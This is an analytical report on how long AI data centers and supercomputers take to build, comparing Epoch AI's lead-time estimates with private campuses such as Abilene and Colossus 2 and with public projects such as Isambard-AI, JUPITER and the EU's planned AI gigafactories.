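| Operations, at 35% utilisation | Starting with Building 1 | Waiting for all eight | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 23 May 2026 | 20 December 2026 | 7 |
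| 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 September 2026 | 13 February 2027 | 5 |
| 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 1 November 2026 | 24 March 2027 | just under 5 |

Any run larger than the last one also saves just under five months. This assumes the company can add chips during the run without losing much time and doesn't need the early buildings for anything else. In practice a lab would also use them for experiments and to serve customers, so the real saving for one model is probably smaller.

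### Epoch AI's estimate of lead times by spending

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how the lead time grows with the amount that a lab spends on computing. It identified the main constraint at each level of spending:

| Main constraint | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
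| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year. The table roughly supports this. Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds about 4.5 years, or 1.1 years per step.

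The authors expected longer lead times to slow the growth of computing power because investors don't know what it will earn. Making a cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much, and few investors would risk that at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting model is on the market, and then decide about the next one. The longer each wait lasts, the slower the growth:

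| Time between tenfold increases | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 times |
| 3 years | 2.2 times |
| 4 years | 1.8 times |

OpenAI's computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made its estimate. At that rate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 after adjusting for lead times. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because labs could devote a larger share of their computing power to training. After that, labs would have less computing power for experiments than the old trend implied, and AI progress would slow.

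### Testing the estimate against finished sites

Epoch AI now estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This makes it possible to place the finished sites in the 2025 table:

| Site and stage | Computing hardware | Lead time in the 2025 table | Months from land clearing or first site work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first building | $2.7 billion | 12–24 months | 16 |
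| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | $3.6 billion | 12–24 months | 4 |
| New Carlisle, first seven buildings | $10 billion | 24–36 months | 16 |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | $21 billion | 24–36 months | 29 |
| New Carlisle, 16 buildings | $24 billion | 24–36 months | 25 |
| Colossus 2, at 946 MW | $25 billion | 24–36 months | 16 |

Two of the three gigawatt sites fall within the range, and Colossus 2 was eight months faster than the range's lower end. (The article's text gives a wider range of one to three years for a very large data center alone, which would include Colossus 2.) The forecast was quite good, given that none of these campuses had reached a gigawatt when it was made.

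The months in the last column leave out part of the lead time as Epoch AI defined it, which runs from the planning of a project to the deployment of the model. Adding seven months of training to Abilene's 29 gives 36 months, not counting planning. By that definition, a model that needed the whole campus would take more than three years, so the estimate for open land was probably somewhat too short.

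The tenfold rule holds reasonably well within a single campus. Abilene's capacity grew eightfold in 13 months, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 14 months. The same calculation gives 13 months for Colossus 2 and 25 for New Carlisle, but the New Carlisle figure is a long extrapolation because capacity there only a little more than doubled in the period.

The rule works badly for comparing different builders. In the records that Globaia republishes, a 42 MW building in Norway took 18 months from the start of construction, while xAI took 16 months to reach 946 MW at Colossus 2. Having a building, chips and electricity at the start seems to matter more than the size of the project.

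Rentals can now also exceed the table's $30 million limit. Anthropic got access to Colossus 1 in about a month, and the cluster's computing hardware is worth about $9 billion at Epoch AI's rate, 300 times that limit. This doesn't refute the rule, since xAI had to build the cluster first.

The expected date for Meta's Hyperion, one of the article's examples, has moved earlier, whereas most promised dates have moved later. In 2025 Epoch AI said the project would take four to five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the first phase, which is larger than the 1.5 GW it had in mind, to start in January 2028.

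### Has growth slowed?

So far the labs' spending on computing hasn't slowed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, almost four times as much. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives longer-term growth of three times a year for OpenAI and four times for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

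Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

A lab's computing can grow faster than the world's total only if the lab takes a larger share of it. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing. If that share started at 25% and the labs' computing grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5 times, they would need all of it after about three years, or after almost eight if their computing grew threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that speeding up production enough to avoid this limit would require dramatic economic changes, because spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

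The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared at the labs, mainly because investors didn't wait for results from earlier sites. OpenAI and its partners named five more Stargate sites in September 2025, the same month the first building at Abilene started running. A long lead time delays each site, but it doesn't reduce the growth rate if companies start the next site before they know what the last one earned.

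That could change if lenders become more cautious. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's projects that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. AI debt issuance then fell sharply in September. If investors now want to see returns before they pay for the next campus, the mechanism Epoch AI described in 2025 would start to apply, but later than expected.

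### Can money, early permits or automation shorten the wait?

Epoch AI discussed several ways to shorten lead times but still expected a slowdown. It acknowledged that a tenfold increase might add only four months "instead of 8 months", which is odd because its own rule gives a year. Growth at the finished campuses does not support a figure as low as four months.

Spending more helps most when it shortens the longest of the three waits. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a gigawatt campus loses more than $5 billion. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive has put the cost of its data centers with gas plants at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips. At that rate, paying the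 extra $8–10 billion makes sense only if it saves more than about a year and a half to two years. A lab that expects to lose customers to a rival may reasonably pay more.

It isn't clear that Crusoe's gas plants at Abilene saved much time. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses grid power, reached a gigawatt four months faster than Abilene, counting from land clearing. But Amazon could get a large grid connection there, and many builders can't get one.

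One customer can pay to move ahead in the queue for turbines, but that doesn't increase the number available to the whole industry. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear would have to build new factories, which at usual margins pay off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A buyer that wants them to expand faster may therefore have to guarantee orders for much longer than it can forecast its own needs.

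Early permitting is cheaper and probably the better option for most companies. Epoch AI suggests starting it before the funding is in place. If a company already had a permitted site and a power contract when it decided to build, it could use the low values for power and the building in the campus schedule:

- 16 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 26 months instead of 40

The company would have spent the other 14 months or more before the decision, when a delay does much less harm. But it could end up paying for land and studies it never uses, or the rules could change in the meantime, as they did in Texas in August.

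Automation is the most speculative reply. Epoch AI mentions robots that speed up construction and AI systems that improve the design. In the middle schedule, cutting construction from 24 months to 12 would save no time, because the company would still wait 30 months for power. Faster construction would help only if power also arrived sooner, for example because automated factories made turbines faster or grid operators automated their studies. Even then, the company would need four to eleven months to train and release the model once the cluster was running.

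## Public computing projects timed by the same steps

Isambard-AI in Britain took about 24 months from the government's first enquiries to full operation, and JUPITER in Germany took 41 months from the choice of its site. Each has less than 2% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Decisions and tendering for the EU's planned AI gigafactories will probably take two years before anyone signs a contract, longer than the 18 months allowed for construction.

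The table gives the main dates for five public or publicly led projects. A "P" marks a plan or projection.

| Project | Funding decision | Site | Main contract | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | September 2023 | Science park in Bristol, September 2023 | October 2023 | July 2025 |
| JUPITER | No single date | Jülich, June 2022 | October 2023 | November 2025 |
| Large EU gigafactory, first phase | July 2026 | Each bidder proposes one | February–March 2027 (P) | August–September 2028 (P) |
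| Equinox, United States | October 2025 | Argonne National Laboratory | Not published | First half of 2026 (P) |
| Solstice, United States | October 2025 | Argonne National Laboratory | Not published | No date |

### Isambard-AI

In July 2023 the British government asked supercomputer operators whether any of them could host a large AI machine within 12 months. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that the University of Bristol proposed a system with 3,000 GPUs in mid-July. The government announced the award on 13 September, and the university gave the contract to the manufacturer HPE in mid-October, three and a half months after the first enquiry. By then the planned system had grown to 5,448 GH200s, Nvidia modules that each combine a CPU with an H100-type GPU.

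HPE installed the first 168 chips early, only 3% of the system, and their first full test was on 26 March 2024. That was more than five months after contract signature, according to the dates McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give, though they write that it took under four. Four months is the time since site work began in late November.

The rest took much longer. According to the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025), the site was an empty car park on 3 June 2024, and the remaining 5,280 chips were all in place a year later. The university launched the full system on 17 July 2025, 21 months after the contract. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues had expected it to take 12 months. An early report, Digitalisation World's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, gave an even earlier delivery date of summer 2024.

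The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* says that systems of this size usually take three to five years from funding to deployment. Isambard-AI was deployed quickly by that standard, despite the delay.

### JUPITER

JUPITER is Europe's first exascale supercomputer, a machine that can perform 10¹⁸ high-precision calculations per second. It serves scientific simulation as well as AI. A slide from the Jülich research center, in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025), dates the project step by step:

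| Step | Date | Months since the choice of site |
|---|---|---|
| Jülich becomes the host | June 2022 | 0 |
| Tender opens | January 2023 | 7 |
| Contract for the computer | October 2023 | 16 |
| Data center | September 2024 | 27 |
| Early access | October 2024 | 28 |
| First entry in the TOP500 ranking | June 2025 | 36 |
| One exaflop reached | November 2025 | 41 |

The slide also lists a national strategy in 2018. Counting from then would give about seven years, but a strategy is a much less definite starting point than the choice of a site.

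When the suppliers signed the contract for the JUPITER supercomputer, Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023) gave 2024 as the expected launch year. Some users got early access that year, but the machine did not reach its target performance until about November 2025. The separate contract for the building may have contributed to the delay. Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024) reported that contract in January 2024, three months after the one for the computer.

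JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times Isambard-AI's 5,448. But its advertised 8-bit speed, more than 40 exaflops, is only about twice Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops. Isambard-AI's figure is twice what 5,448 H100s can normally do, so it probably assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations.

### The EU's gigafactories

The European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. At the time, it wanted three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). It now wants up to seven sites. Groups of companies and other partners will build and run the sites, and EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, will pay for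 part of the computing time.

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these minimum sizes:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 15–30 MW | 40,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 20–50 MW |
| Full size | 75,000 H100-equivalents, 120 MW | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 150 MW |

A large site could meet the minimum with about 39,000 B200s, fewer than the original 100,000 chips. Bidders may build more, though, and larger proposals score higher.

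The contracts for large sites could follow about two years after the announcement:

| Step | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest close | 20 June 2025 | 4 |
| EU regulation takes effect | 20 January 2026 | 11 |
| Call for tenders opens | 30 July 2026 | 17 |
| Bids due | 30 December 2026 | 22 |
| Contracts signed | February–March 2027 (P) | 24–25 |
| First phase running | August–September 2028 (P) | 42–43 |
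| Full size | August–September 2029 (P) | 54–55 |

The contract date is a projection from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), which allows roughly two months between the bid deadline and signature. The last two dates assume the builders use all the time the contract permits, 18 months for the first phase and 12 for the expansion. The expansion needs EU money that will not be available before 2028, so it could start late or not at all.

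The schedule has already slipped several times. EuroHPC JU planned to open the call in "February 2026 or later" but opened it at the end of July. Bids were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the first extension, to 3 December, came after no bids had arrived. That is weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained and bidders often wait until the end. At the end of November, the deadline for large sites moved again to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The deadline for medium sites is now 4 February 2027, because some member states still have to complete their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

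Building the site in 18 months looks achievable for an experienced builder with power available. Public payments start only when the site is ready to operate, which gives the builder a reason to hurry. But a bidder can qualify with experience of a single 5 MW AI site, the size of Isambard-AI, and the new site could be up to 30 times as large.

### Equinox and Solstice

On 28 October 2025, the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced two systems, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists 10,000 Blackwell GPUs for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. If the GPUs are B200s, Equinox has about 25,000 H100-equivalents and needs roughly 21 MW of IT power.

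Construction of Equinox was to start immediately. NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026, at most eight months after the announcement, while the department promised delivery only "in 2026". JUPITER, which is about the same size, took 25 months from its contract. This comparison favours Equinox because its figure is a plan, and JUPITER took much longer than planned. The partners may also have ordered Equinox's chips before the announcement.

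Solstice would be a fairer test of public against private speed. With 100,000 B200s, it would match Abilene's first two buildings, which have 206 MW of IT power and took 19 months from land clearing. But the partners gave no date for it, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. Solstice is also only partly public, since companies are to invest in it and use it, according to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*.

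### Where the extra time comes from

| Project | H100-equivalents | Power | Months of deciding and tendering | Months of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | under 5 MW | 3½ | 21 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | roughly 20 MW | 16 | 25 |
| Large EU gigafactory, first phase | at least 40,000 | 20–50 MW | 24–25 (P) | up to 18 (P) |
| Abilene, first building | about 127,000 | 103 MW | about 3 (assumed) | 16 |

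JUPITER's power is an estimate based on Isambard-AI, which uses the same type of chip. Building time starts with the main contract for the public projects, and with land clearing for Abilene. Crusoe has not published the date of its decision, so the three months for Abilene are the preparation allowance from the fastest campus schedule.

Compared with Abilene's first building, the public projects took or will take this much longer:

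- Isambard-AI: 5½ months, of which 5 are building
- JUPITER: 22 months, of which 13 are deciding and tendering
- Large EU gigafactory: 23–24 months, of which 21–22 are deciding and tendering

Tendering and the decisions before it therefore account for most of the difference at JUPITER and nearly all of it for the gigafactories. Isambard-AI shows that a public buyer can order almost as fast as a company. But construction was slow for the project's size, since Crusoe built more than 20 times the power capacity in less time.

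Abilene is a demanding benchmark. In the middle schedule for a private campus on empty land, the first building is ready to train a model after 33 months, only eight months sooner than JUPITER. But that schedule includes a 30-month wait for enough power to supply a very large campus, and a 20 MW machine should be easier to connect.

A private project would also need some of the time the EU spends on tendering. Bidders have to document their control of the land, the state of their permits and the available grid capacity. A company that builds without a tender has to do this work too, and a bidder that does it during the tender can start building soon after it wins.

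### How the quick projects saved time

Bristol saved the most time before construction. It was about to install another supercomputer, so it already had a site with space and 5 MW of power. Planning permission on the science park took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. The government asked for the largest system that would fit within the 5 MW. A public buyer that wants 100 MW is much less likely to find a ready site.

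The university also avoided a new tender by using an existing framework agreement, according to its notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. The contract followed about a month after the government announced the funding, while JUPITER's tender took nine months. A direct award gives up some competition on price, but a framework agreed in advance limits that loss.

Both machines are in prefabricated modular halls. The first hall in Bristol arrived by truck on 11 March 2024, and workers assembled it in 24 hours. The chips were running two weeks later. JUPITER's hall has about 50 container modules on 2,300 square metres, according to ParTec, one of the suppliers. The hall was ready about eight months after its contract. At the same power per module, a hall as powerful as Abilene's first building would need around 250 modules. Neither project shows that a factory could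 deliver that many as quickly, though it may be possible.

Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol center, told NVIDIA that the team did everything in parallel. The team ordered the GPUs early and had the halls built while crews prepared the site. A public buyer can copy this only if it is allowed to spend money before all approvals are final.

The US Department of Energy avoided part of the wait by renting. Oracle was to give it immediate access to existing Nvidia chips while construction at Argonne went ahead.

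### What two years of waiting costs

Suppose a public buyer decides in December 2026 to buy 150,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of Colossus 2. It takes two years to place the order and another 18 months to get the cluster running. If the largest private site keeps doubling every seven months, the buyer falls behind as follows:

| Stage | Months since the decision | Doublings of the largest site | Buyer's cluster compared with the largest site |
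|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Running, if ordered at once | 18 | 2.6 | 1.7% |
| Order placed after two years | 24 | 3.4 | 0.9% |
| Running after that order | 42 | 6 | 0.2% |

Over the two years, the cluster's size relative to the largest site falls by a factor of about 11. If doubling took 14 months instead of seven, it would still fall by a factor of 3.3, and the final share would be about 1.3%.

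New chips arrive every year or two, so one or two generations would come out before the order is placed and two or three before the cluster runs. This is a problem for a buyer whose tender names a particular chip. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use a chip chosen in 2023, and by the time they were fully running, Oracle was installing the next generation at Abilene. EuroHPC JU avoids the problem by setting a minimum performance level and asking for the latest chips.

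A buyer that fixes its budget instead of its cluster's size recovers some of the loss. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year as the year before, or 1.8 times as much after two years. The cluster's computing power relative to the largest site would then fall by a factor of about six, instead of 11.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories have already shrunk relative to xAI's largest cluster. When the EU announced its plan in February 2025, xAI had just expanded Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips, so a gigafactory with 100,000 would have been half as large. By late November 2026, with bids still outstanding, the 100,000 H100-equivalents required of a large gigafactory equaled 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.
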